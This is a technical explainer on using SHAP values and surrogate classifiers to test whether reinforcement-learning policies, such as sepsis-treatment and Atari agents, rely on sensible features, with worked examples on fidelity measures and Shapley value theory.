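# Using SHAP values to judge whether a learned policy decides on sensible grounds

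## What the method is and what "sensible reasoning" could mean

SHAP values divide a model's output among its inputs. Researchers use them to examine machine-learned decision rules, for example to see which measurements contributed to a recommended drug dose or to a factory controller's choice to start another compressor. If the measurements with the largest SHAP values are ones an expert would consult, researchers often conclude that the rule rests on sensible grounds. Many of the published cases come from intensive care.

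The system being examined is called the agent. At each decision, it receives a state, which is all the information it has about its situation at that moment, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule, usually learned, for choosing an action based on the state. One example is the AI Clinician, an agent that recommends treatment for sepsis, a disordered response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) explain its parts for lay readers in a critique, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Each state is a four-hour summary of the patient's measurements, which the system sorts into one of 750 categories. Each action is one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid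 and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels), with five levels of each. A feature is a single measured quantity in the description of a state, such as heart rate.

Many such policies come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards rather than correct answers. At each step the agent chooses an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, and its goal is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). Later rewards usually count for a little less, so the agent maximises the expected value of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, trained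 an agent to set the dose of a sedative every six hours. The reward was −1 when delirium occurred, +1 at the end of a stay without any, and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma$ at 0.99. The agent learned from hospital records of the doses doctors had given and what happened next, with no dose marked as right or wrong.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a feature attribution method, which means it gives each feature a number for its part in a model's output. A feature's SHAP value is its share of the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction, under a rule from game theory. If a model puts the chance of a high dose at 0.9 for one patient and at 0.3 on average, that patient's SHAP values add up to 0.6, and some of them may be negative. The output being explained can vary. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith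 and Şimşek (2025) distinguish an agent's behaviour from the outcomes it achieves and the predictions it makes. This report is about explaining behaviour, the agent's choice of action.

In the usual procedure, researchers run the agent on many states and record the action it chooses in each. They train a separate model, the surrogate classifier, to predict those actions from the features. They then measure its fidelity, which is how well its predictions match the agent's actions on states it wasn't trained on. Next, they compute SHAP values for the classifier's predictions on a set of test states and average each feature's absolute values over those states to get its global importance. Finally, they ask experts whether the most important features make sense.

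Lee and colleagues did most of this with their sedation agent and repeated it for the doctors' own doses. Inspired oxygen, heart rate, body temperature and platelet count ranked highest in both cases. Lee and colleagues call the approach indirect and ask readers to treat the result as an approximation. Some researchers apply SHAP to the policy itself and fit a surrogate for other purposes. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) does this for agents that play video games.

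### Why people use it

Anyone with a neural policy's file can print its contents, but this helps very little in understanding how the policy makes decisions. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small network that takes 17 clinical features and scores ten dose levels of an anti-inflammatory steroid. It has two layers of 256 units between input and output, and so roughly 72,000 adjustable weights, none of which by itself represents a rule such as "give less when glucose is high".

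The obvious alternative is to try the policy on patients and see how they do, but a bad policy could harm them. Lee and colleagues call it "neither feasible nor ethical" to deploy an unproven model in intensive care without thorough checks on existing data. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) likewise call for randomised trials before bedside use of their agent, which decides hour by hour whether to start a second vasopressor. Testing on machinery carries a similar but milder risk. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for factory air compressors entirely in simulation, because an agent that learns by exploring is a risk to real equipment.

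That leaves estimates from old records, which can be very imprecise. Doctors seldom did exactly what the agent would have done, so few records show how the agent's policy would perform. Lee and colleagues tried two methods of estimation on their main dataset. With a fitted model of future reward, the agent scored higher than the doctors, 0.390 to −0.051. With a method that gives more weight to hospital stays in which the doctors' doses matched the agent's, the agent scored lower, −0.475 to 0.283. The agent's confidence interval under the second method ran from −3.197 to 1.222, because the 2,531 admissions carried only about as much information as 3.33 matching ones would have. When evidence about results is this weak, it is natural to want evidence about the grounds for the decisions. But that evidence can't replace evidence about results, because a policy can use all the right measurements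 and still harm people.

### A small treatment example

An artificial case where we know everything about the agent makes it easier to see what SHAP values can and cannot detect. Suppose an agent decides whether to give a vasopressor, and its state has three yes/no features: low blood pressure, high lactate and night shift. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Each feature is true half the time, and the three are independent unless the text says otherwise, so the eight possible states are equally common. The agent gives the drug only when blood pressure is low and lactate is high.

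| Blood pressure | Lactate | Action by day | Action by night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Give | Give |
| Low | Normal | Withhold | Withhold |
| Normal | High | Withhold | Withhold |
| Normal | Normal | Withhold | Withhold |

With true coded as 1 and false as 0, the policy is the product of pressure and lactate, and the agent treats a quarter of all states. The rule is adapted from the definition of septic shock given by Jeter and colleagues, in which blood pressure stays low despite fluids, the patient needs vasopressors, and lactate exceeds 2 mmol/L. Jeter and colleagues point out that some septic patients need vasopressors even though their lactate is normal. This agent would leave them untreated, so the rule is not good medicine, but it counts as correct in this example.

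### Three claims

Komorowski and colleagues wrote, in a passage that Jeter and colleagues quote in order to dispute it, that the AI Clinician's decisions "relied primarily on sensible clinical and biological parameters". People who say that an agent's decisions rest on sensible reasoning may be claiming any of the following:

1. The relevance claim: the agent relies on relevant features and not on irrelevant ones.
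2. The use claim: the agent uses those features in the right direction and combination.
3. The process claim: the agent's internal process resembles a justification that an expert would accept.

An agent relies on a feature if changing that feature alone can change its action. The most direct evidence for the relevance claim therefore comes from altering one feature of a state, keeping the others fixed and running the agent again. In the treatment example, switching between day and night never changes the action. Switching blood pressure changes it in the four states with high lactate but not in the other four, so a tester who tried only patients with normal lactate would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores blood pressure. One changed action is enough to prove reliance, but showing that an agent does not rely on a feature requires checking all the states that matter.

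SHAP rankings are less direct evidence, but researchers read them as support for the relevance claim. *Compositional Q-learning for electrolyte repletion with imbalanced patient sub-populations* (2021) has a section heading about policies "that rely on relevant features". The evidence is SHAP values from a simulated task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, in which the cart's position ranked highest, matching prior intuition. Judging relevance requires such intuition, because no attribution method can determine which features should matter. Zhang and colleagues list gender with heart rate, blood pressure and respiratory rate among the key variables for steroid dosing, both for their agent and for the doctors, but deciding whether gender belongs there takes medical knowledge.

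A ranking is much weaker evidence for the use claim. Two more agents that see the same three features show why. A reversed agent gives the drug only when pressure and lactate are both normal, which is close to the worst thing it could do. A lenient agent gives the drug when either warning sign is present. If each agent has a surrogate classifier that copies it perfectly, these two and the original all have the same global importance scores, with pressure and lactate tied and night shift at zero. An expert who saw only the ranking would therefore have to approve all three agents or none. The original and reversed agents have the same scores because swapping the two values of pressure and the two values of lactate turns one agent into the other, and each value is equally common, so the averages don't change. The lenient agent treats exactly the patients the reversed agent doesn't, so each SHAP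 value changes sign but keeps its size, and averaging absolute values discards the sign.

Individual SHAP values have signs, and plotting them against the feature's value shows some of the direction of its effect. Observing how the agent responds as several features vary together gives better evidence. Bezold and colleagues held air pressure at five fixed levels between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, and at each level swept the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At the lower pressures the agent's output rose with demand, and with several compressors it rose in steps, much as an operator would switch on one machine after another. SHAP had already ranked pressure as the most important feature, but only the sweep showed that the agent responded to pressure and demand together in a way that made physical sense.

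Jeter and colleagues looked for the same type of evidence. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from the records of 5,366 patients and plotted its recommendations against one patient's mean arterial pressure. For much of a fifteen-hour stretch, the pressure was below the usual target of 65 mm Hg, yet the agent recommended no treatment at all. This result comes from one patient and a reconstruction that used one-hour steps instead of the original's four-hour steps, so it does not prove that the original system made the same error. But even a very high importance score for blood pressure would not rebut it. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply from the AI Clinician's developers, concedes that the first model "could have learnt some incorrect decisions". It also stresses that doctors disagree about how much fluid to give and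 when to start vasopressors, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* also describes the balance between the two as debated. Where experts disagree, there is no agreed standard for judging the use claim.

Overall patterns of treatment can also roughly support the use claim. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) calls a policy's recommendations "at least roughly sensible" because sicker patients receive more treatment, as they do from doctors. This is evidence about the direction in which treatment changes with severity, and it comes from the policy's actions rather than a ranking of features. Some of the agreement with doctors was inevitable, because the agent could not recommend a vasopressor in any state where the records showed none. That limit partly explains why it recommended less treatment for healthier patients.

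The process claim needs evidence from inside the agent. Suppose there are two versions of the treatment agent. One checks the blood pressure and then the lactate, which is roughly how a doctor would explain the decision. The other looks up its answer in a stored list of the eight states. Both choose the same action in all eight states, so no test that feeds in those states and records the actions can distinguish them, and perfect surrogate classifiers for the two would have identical SHAP values. The difference matters mainly when a state turns up that nobody tested, because a stored list gives no reason to expect a good answer there.

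To support the process claim, a researcher would have to find the part of the network that seems to represent low blood pressure, alter it, and see whether the action changes as the proposed justification predicts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns explanations of language models, states that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it, which requires comparing predictions with the model's behaviour under intervention. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. They use proxies that rest on different assumptions, so different checks may still lead to different conclusions.

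Expert approval is not this type of check. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process). An explanation can have either without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely the inputs a model highlights resemble those people marked. Asking doctors whether the top features make sense is much the same test, and it would give the same result for the stored list as for the agent that checks pressure and then lactate.

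Jeter and colleagues raise a related objection to the AI Clinician, which is that a feature-importance score covers all patients and time points together, so it can't explain the agent's reasoning for any individual dose. They were referring to scores from a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. SHAP partly answers this objection because it produces a separate set of values for every decision. But it still assigns those values to the inputs, while a doctor's justification is mostly about the steps between the inputs and the dose.

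## Recording the agent's decisions and training a classifier on them

A surrogate classifier learns from a table with one row per decision, containing the features of the state and the action the agent chose. The classifier can only learn about features that vary in the table and actions that occur in it. In the treatment example, a classifier trained only on patients with normal lactate would learn that none of the features matters.

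### Which states to record

Where a simulator exists, researchers usually let the agent run and record what it does. Qian and colleagues ran each of their agents for 1,000 episodes (complete games) and recorded every state with the action the agent took. A table made this way contains each state as often as the agent meets it. But a competent agent rarely gets into trouble, so few rows show how it behaves when it does. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, varied the play by starting each game with a different number of idle moves. In a second set of games, they also replaced the agent's action with its previous one a quarter of the time.

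For sepsis agents, researchers instead take states from hospital records and find the action the agent would choose in each. Doctors' decisions led to those states, so how well they represent the states the agent would itself reach depends on how often it agrees with doctors. Lan, Yu and Charles, in *From Black Box to Bedside*, trained sepsis agents on intensive-care records. A baseline agent agreed with the doctors on 23.1% of decisions, and a version trained partly to imitate them agreed on 90.6%. If each agreement were independent of the last, the imitating agent would match a doctor six times in a row in 55% of cases, and the baseline agent in about one in 6,600. Historical states are a good sample for studying what either agent would advise a doctor who consulted it, but a poor one for studying what the baseline agent would do if it were in charge. *Approximating Shapley Explanations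 in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies Shapley values to the policy without a surrogate, also considers how to explain an agent from data that another policy generated.

A third option is to invent the states. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, asked three language models, all since superseded, to estimate kidney function for 20,000 simulated patients. Each patient's age, sex, race and creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys clear) were drawn separately at random, so race was unrelated to the other three. In a regression fitted to GPT-4's answers, estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients than for otherwise identical white patients, an adjustment that medicine has abandoned. The models gave estimates rather than actions, but the same design would work for an agent that recommends doses. However,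 separate draws can produce patients who could not exist. For example, Han and colleagues' heart disease experiment included systolic and diastolic blood pressure, and drawing them separately can put the diastolic above the systolic. An agent's decisions about such patients may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

### What the classifier should predict

The simplest label is drug or no drug. If the agent chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, the analyst could also train the classifier to predict the vasopressor level alone, or the full combination. Coarse labels give the classifier more examples of each class, but they hide some of the agent's behaviour. For example, a feature that only moves the agent from a small dose to a large one has no effect on a drug-or-no-drug label.

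Doses have an order, so it can make sense to predict the dose as a number, but most other actions have no order. One surrogate that Qian and colleagues tried was a linear regression that predicted the action's index and rounded it to the nearest whole number. In the game RoadRunner, which has 18 possible actions, if actions 4 and 12 were equally plausible in a state, the regression would predict action 8, an unrelated move. That surrogate earned essentially none of the agent's reward.

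Many agents produce a probability for each action, and recording only the most probable action can hide how the state affects the decision. Suppose an agent gives a drug with probability 0.95 when blood pressure is low and 0.55 when it is normal. The most probable action is "give" in both cases, so a classifier trained on that label would show no effect of blood pressure, while a model trained on the probabilities would show a difference of 0.4. If anything can override the agent, as in the Atari games with repeated actions, the row should contain the action the agent chose, even if a different one was carried out.

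### Splitting the data and choosing a model

Fidelity is only meaningful when measured on states the classifier has not seen. A patient's state at noon is nearly the same as at four o'clock, with the same age and almost the same weight, so if the analyst assigns rows to the training and test sets at random, most test rows will have a near-copy in the training set. The classifier can then score well by identifying the patient. It will rely on features that do this, such as exact weight, and weight will appear important in the SHAP values. Keeping all rows from the same patient or episode in one set prevents this.

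Even testing on separate episodes can fail if the episodes resemble each other. Sieusahai and Guzdial tested their decision-tree surrogates with a five-fold split of the states from 25 episodes, and then on five new episodes. Agreement with the agent fell from 74% to 58% in Boxing and from 88% to 68% in Demon Attack. But it rose in eight of the thirteen games, including Space Invaders, where it went from 79% to 99.5%. The new episodes differed from the old ones only in starting with 25 to 29 idle moves instead of 0 to 24, so some were probably close to repeats. When random repeated actions made play more varied, agreement in Space Invaders fell instead, from 78% to 65%.

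The usual classifiers are built from decision trees, which apply a series of yes/no tests to the features. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Boosted trees are grown one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Both usually predict better than a single tree, but nobody can read hundreds of trees, so SHAP is used to explain their predictions. A shallow tree can be read directly. In the treatment example, a tree that tests pressure and then lactate reproduces the agent exactly, and an expert could judge it without an attribution method. Lan and colleagues distilled their sepsis policies into shallow trees with a reported fidelity of at least 0.998, so this is sometimes possible with real agents too. It helps to check that the printed tree is the one that was tested. Qian and colleagues print only the top three levels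 of their trees, but their results come from the full trees.

The model also has to be able to express the policy. Suppose an agent gives the drug when exactly one of the two warning signs is present. Logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature, can get at most three of the four combinations of pressure and lactate right, while a tree with two levels of questions gets all four. It is therefore sensible to try several models and compare their fidelity before looking at any SHAP values. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) did this for a language model that scores writing. It used a random forest of 100 trees as the surrogate, tested it on a held-out fifth of the data, and compared its fidelity with that of other feature-based models before interpreting it. High fidelity doesn't guarantee the right attributions, though, since *Surrogate Fidelity*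 (2026) found that language models can agree in their predictions but differ in their attributions.

### When the classifier and the agent see different things

The AI Clinician bases its recommendation only on which of 750 categories a patient falls into, so two patients in the same category get the same recommendation, however much their lactate differs. A classifier that receives the exact lactate has information that the agent's designers discarded. This does no harm if the classifier uses lactate only to work out the category, but with limited data it may also fit lactate differences within a category, which have no effect on the agent's recommendation.

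Hospital records can cause worse mistakes. Suppose an analyst studying Lan and colleagues' imitating agent includes the doctor's dose for the same time step as a feature. That dose alone would predict the agent's choice about 91% of the time, and SHAP would probably rank it above every measurement, even though the agent doesn't receive it before choosing. For each feature, the analyst should check whether the agent received it, in what form, and whether it arrived before the agent chose. If a feature the agent never received improves the classifier's predictions, it is a proxy for something else.

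The classifier may also lack an input that the agent had. If the analyst in the treatment example leaves out lactate, the agent seems to treat half of the patients who have low pressure for no reason. No classifier can then agree with the agent in more than 75% of states, and one that always withholds treatment would also reach 75%. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) reports that, in a game where two agents cook together, surrogates needed features describing the partner, such as what it was holding, to reproduce the agent's actions.

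Atari agents receive pixels as input, which are useless as features for an expert to judge. Sieusahai and Guzdial therefore grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into objects and gave the classifier each object's position, velocity and appearance, so that features of the paddle or the ball could appear in a ranking. An agent that receives several recent frames has information about its last action, so they added that action as a feature for the games with repeated actions. They attribute the poor result in Boxing to the lack of features for the objects' relative positions, which the agent's policy seemed to depend on.

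Language-model agents are harder still, because their input is text. *TabAgent* (Levy, Shlomov and colleagues, 2026) trained boosted trees to replace GPT-5.4 in shortlisting tools for an agent's next steps. Each row described a situation and one candidate tool, and the label was whether a successful run had used that tool. Classifiers that received only the raw text did badly. Trees trained on features extracted from the agent's logs found nearly all the tools that the successful runs had used, and using these trees in a live agent left its success rate about the same.

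This is good evidence that a table of features can predict a language-model agent's choices. The table is less useful for explaining them, though that was not the aim. One feature is the thought the agent writes on its way to a decision. If SHAP ranked that feature first, an expert would learn that the agent tends to do what it has just written, but not which facts about the task led to the thought. Another feature records whether tools appeared together in similar past runs, a statistic that GPT-5.4 may never have had. And because the labels come only from successful runs, the table contains little about how the agent chooses when it is about to fail, which a safety reviewer would most want to know.

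### Measuring fidelity

The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of test states in which the surrogate and the agent choose the same action:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\}$$

Here $S$ is the set of test states, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the surrogate's policy. The term in the sum is 1 when both policies choose the same action in a state and 0 otherwise.

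This number can be high even when the surrogate has learned nothing. Suppose an agent treats in 50 of 1,000 states. A classifier that always predicts "withhold" agrees with it 95% of the time, but its output never changes, so all its SHAP values are zero. A second classifier finds 40 of the 50 treated states but wrongly predicts "give" in 60 others. It is the better model of the agent, yet it agrees with the agent in only 930 states, compared with 950 for the first.

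The difference shows up in the recall for each action, which is the share of the agent's choices of that action that the classifier correctly predicts. Balanced accuracy is the average of these recalls, so rare actions count as much as common ones. The analyst can also measure agreement separately in states where a mistake would matter most, and should define those states before seeing the results. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 states have a mean arterial pressure below 65 mm Hg, and the agent treats in 45 of them. The second classifier correctly predicts treatment in 36 of those 45 and wrongly predicts it in 12 of the other 35.

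| Measure | Always "withhold" | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 95% | 93% |
| Recall for "give" | 0% | 80% |
| Recall for "withhold" | 100% | 94% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 87% |
| Agreement when pressure is below 65 | 44% | 74% |

Even the second classifier is wrong in about a quarter of the low-pressure states, so its SHAP values there are less reliable than the 93% suggests.

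In the extreme case, one of Qian and colleagues' agents for the game MsPacman chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. Every surrogate matched it perfectly, and the SHAP values were negligible. Very high fidelity needs the same scrutiny. If Lan and colleagues' 0.998 is the share of states in which their trees match the agent, the trees are wrong in at most two states per thousand, but they could still omit a dose that the agent recommends that rarely. With 25 actions, some will have only a handful of test states. A recall based on four states can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so each recall should be reported with its number of states.

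When the surrogate predicts a number, analysts often report $R^2$, the share of the variation in the agent's output that the surrogate accounts for. Comparing averages is not enough. In Han and colleagues' kidney experiment, GPT-4's mean estimate was 111.7 and the surrogate's was 111.0, but GPT-4's answers bunched around particular values while the surrogate's were spread smoothly. They also showed that their surrogate of GPT-4's heart-disease estimates predicted heart disease in real patients slightly better than a standard risk formula. But a surrogate could predict heart disease well because it left out some of GPT-4's mistakes, which would make it a worse guide to GPT-4.

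### Running the surrogate in the agent's place

A surrogate that agrees with the agent in most recorded states can behave very differently over a whole episode. One wrong action may lead to a state that the agent would have avoided, where the surrogate has no training examples and is likely to go wrong again. Letting the surrogate make all the decisions shows whether its errors build up and whether they fall in states that matter for the reward.

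*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) describes groups of 17 language-model agents that repeatedly chose to hold back, stay or advance. A surrogate predicted the probabilities of these choices from numbers describing what the other agents were doing. It correctly predicted "stay" when the others were arranged symmetrically. But when it replaced the language model in group runs, it also predicted "stay" in situations where the language model would have moved. The researchers added features that distinguished the two cases, froze the new surrogate and tested it on 44 new group runs. A surrogate repaired to fit a known failure needs to be tested on data that played no part in the repair. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) found a similar gap with simulated people, where surrogates that were better at predicting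 single responses were not always better at reproducing how often people changed their minds.

Similar reward is still weaker evidence that a surrogate matches the agent than it seems, because different behaviour can earn it. The 2024 study of cooperating agents also covers a surrogate for an agent that balances a pole on a cart. The surrogate succeeded in 78.16% of runs and the agent in 78.65%. Yet the correlation between the two in average cart movement was only 0.26, so they drove the cart rather differently.

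This test is mostly impractical for sepsis agents, because estimates from old records are often too imprecise to distinguish the surrogate from the agent. Clinical researchers therefore have to rely on agreement between the two, so recall and high-stakes states matter more to them than to people who study games.

### SILVER and ReShap

Three connected papers combine SHAP with surrogates that can act in the agent's place. In all three, the SHAP values describe the agent's own policy, and the surrogate is meant to be a readable version of that policy. The first paper, *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025), introduced the method now called SILVER. It computes each feature's SHAP value in many states, which gives a list of values for each state, and sorts the lists into as many clusters as there are actions. It then finds states on the border between two clusters,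 where the agent should be close to undecided, and fits a straight-line boundary through them.

They tried this on two simple tasks with two actions each. In the pole-balancing task, one of the resulting rules was to push the cart left when

$$-0.5x - 0.687\dot{x} - 1.09\theta - \dot{\theta} - 0.018 > 0$$

and right otherwise, where $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ is the pole's angle and the dots mark their speeds. If the pole leans right, the expression becomes smaller and the cart moves right to catch it. Unlike a ranking, a rule like this shows an expert the direction of each effect. Over ten episodes, the rules for all three agents reached the maximum reward of 500. In the second task, driving a car out of a valley, two of the three rules earned more than the agents they came from.

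SILVER assumes that each cluster corresponds to an action, which becomes doubtful with more than two actions. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) kept the clusters but labelled each border state with the action the agent would take there. They applied the method to MsPacman, which has nine actions, and RoadRunner, which has 18. They used one border state per pair of actions, which gave them 36 training examples for MsPacman and 153 for RoadRunner from 1,000 recorded episodes. With so little data, the results were erratic. One surrogate in MsPacman chose the same action as its agent in 82.9% of states but earned little reward. Another, in RoadRunner, matched its agent in only 54.7% of states but earned more reward than the agent did.

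ReShap trains the surrogate on every recorded state instead of on border states. SHAP values no longer affect the surrogate and are used only to describe the agent. Qian and colleagues compared three kinds of surrogate on the two Atari games and on LunarLander, in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The table shows each surrogate's reward as a percentage of the agent's. DQN, PPO and A2C are the algorithms that trained the agents. The table leaves out the Atari agents that only ever took one action.

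| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1471.0 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |

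For the DQN agent in LunarLander, the tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states but earned less than half its reward, while logistic regression agreed in 73.0% and earned almost twice the agent's reward. Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is reasonable for someone who wants a readable policy to use instead of the agent, but fidelity should come first for someone who wants to know why the agent acts as it does. A surrogate that earns almost twice the agent's reward must be acting differently in states that affect the reward, and if the agent has a dangerous habit that the surrogate lacks, studying the surrogate won't reveal it.

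The Atari results are also limited because their features are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these have no explicit meaning. An expert therefore can't judge whether a high SHAP value for feature 12 is sensible. LunarLander's features are physical quantities, and vertical velocity ranked first for all three agents, which makes sense for a landing. But two of those agents were weaker than the third, and the top of the ranking did not reflect this difference.

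## Computing SHAP values for one decision

Once the surrogate classifier matches the agent closely enough, the analyst can ask what contributed to any one of the classifier's predictions. In the treatment example, a perfect surrogate outputs 1 for a patient with low blood pressure and high lactate, while its average output is 0.25. SHAP divides the difference of 0.75 among the three features. This requires a way to work out what the classifier would predict from only some of the features, and a rule, decades older than SHAP, for turning those predictions into one number per feature.

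### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. It divides the proceeds of a cooperative game, in which any group of players, called a coalition, can work together to earn a known amount. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose two employees earn nothing separately and 100 together. Paying each of them what the company would lose without that employee would cost 200, which is more than they earned. Shapley's solution is to imagine the employees arriving one at a time, note how much the profit rises as each one arrives, and average each employee's rises over every possible order of arrival. Each employee then gets 50. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's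 value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

When the rule explains a prediction, the features are the players, and a coalition is a set of features whose values are known. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ the coalition value, which is the model output expected when only the features in $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

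The sum runs over every set $S$ that leaves out feature $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in the set. The square bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of the $n!$ feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$, since there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before it and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 for each of the two sets containing one feature, and 1/3 when $S$ contains both other features.

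Shapley values are the only ones that satisfy four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, which is the prediction minus the average prediction.
- **Symmetry:** if adding either of two features to any set without them changes the coalition value by the same amount, the two features get equal values.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the coalition value gets zero.
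- **Additivity:** if one game is the sum of two others, each feature's value in it is the sum of its values in those two.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, Shapley himself listed three axioms because his efficiency axiom also covered players who add nothing.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) summarises the short proof of uniqueness. Every game in which the empty coalition earns nothing is a weighted sum of simple games, each of which pays out only when a particular group is complete. The dummy axiom gives nothing to players outside the group, and symmetry and efficiency force the members to split the payout equally. Additivity extends these shares to the original game, so only one allocation satisfies all four axioms.

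This result shows how to divide the total once the coalition values are given. It doesn't show how to define those values, and people can reasonably define what a classifier "would predict" without knowing a patient's lactate in different ways. The result therefore doesn't prove that SHAP is the one correct way to explain a model, although people sometimes use it to argue this.

### From Shapley to SHAP

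Researchers were applying Shapley values to statistical models well before SHAP. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe three earlier methods. Shapley regression values require retraining a linear model on every subset of the features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided the retraining by filling in missing features from the training data, and sampled subsets instead of trying them all. Quantitative Input Influence, a broader framework for measuring how inputs affect an output, includes a nearly identical sampling method that was developed independently. A forerunner of the 2017 paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), used the name "expectation Shapley values".

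Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the name SHAP, showed that six existing methods explain a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature. They proved that, for a given definition of missing features, Shapley values are the only numbers of this kind with three properties. Local accuracy means that the constant and the numbers add up to the prediction. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, its number doesn't fall. They built on a 1985 result by Young, who had shown that similar properties uniquely determine Shapley values.

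SHAP is consistent, meaning that a feature's credit never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares SHAP with an older method that lacks this property. Its example is a decision tree that gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else, with an average of 20. The older method credits each feature with the change in the average score when the tree splits on it. For a patient with both symptoms, fever gets 20 and cough gets 40 because the tree tests for fever first, though the two play identical roles. SHAP gives each of them 30. In a second model, cough also adds 10 points of its own, and the tree tests for cough first. The older method lowers cough's credit from 40 to 25, even though cough matters more in this model. SHAP raises it from 30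 to 35. In the paper's survey of 34 people, an equal split was the most popular way to divide the 60 points in the first example. That supports SHAP as a rule for sharing credit, but it doesn't show that the numbers help people understand a model.

### When some features are unknown

Most classifiers need a value for every feature, so the analyst can't leave lactate blank. One option is to replace each unknown feature with a fixed reference value, such as zero. Chen and colleagues use a linear model that includes gender to show how arbitrary this can be. Gender's attribution for a male patient was 0 when they coded male as 0 and −10 when they coded male as 1, although the two models made identical predictions.

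Averaging over many possible replacements avoids depending on one reference. There are two common ways to do it:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's output, $x$ is the state to be explained, $X$ is a state drawn at random from the background data, and $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features. Interventional SHAP (left) keeps the known features of $x$, takes the rest from a background state, runs the classifier on the combination, and averages the output over the background data. Conditional SHAP (right) averages the classifier's output over states that share the known values.

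Suppose the analyst knows only that a patient's blood pressure is low. Interventional SHAP fills in lactate using values from all background patients, while conditional SHAP uses only those with low blood pressure. If blood pressure and lactate are independent, lactate is distributed the same way in both groups and the two coalition values are equal. If low pressure and high lactate tend to occur together, the coalition values differ, and the SHAP values may differ too.

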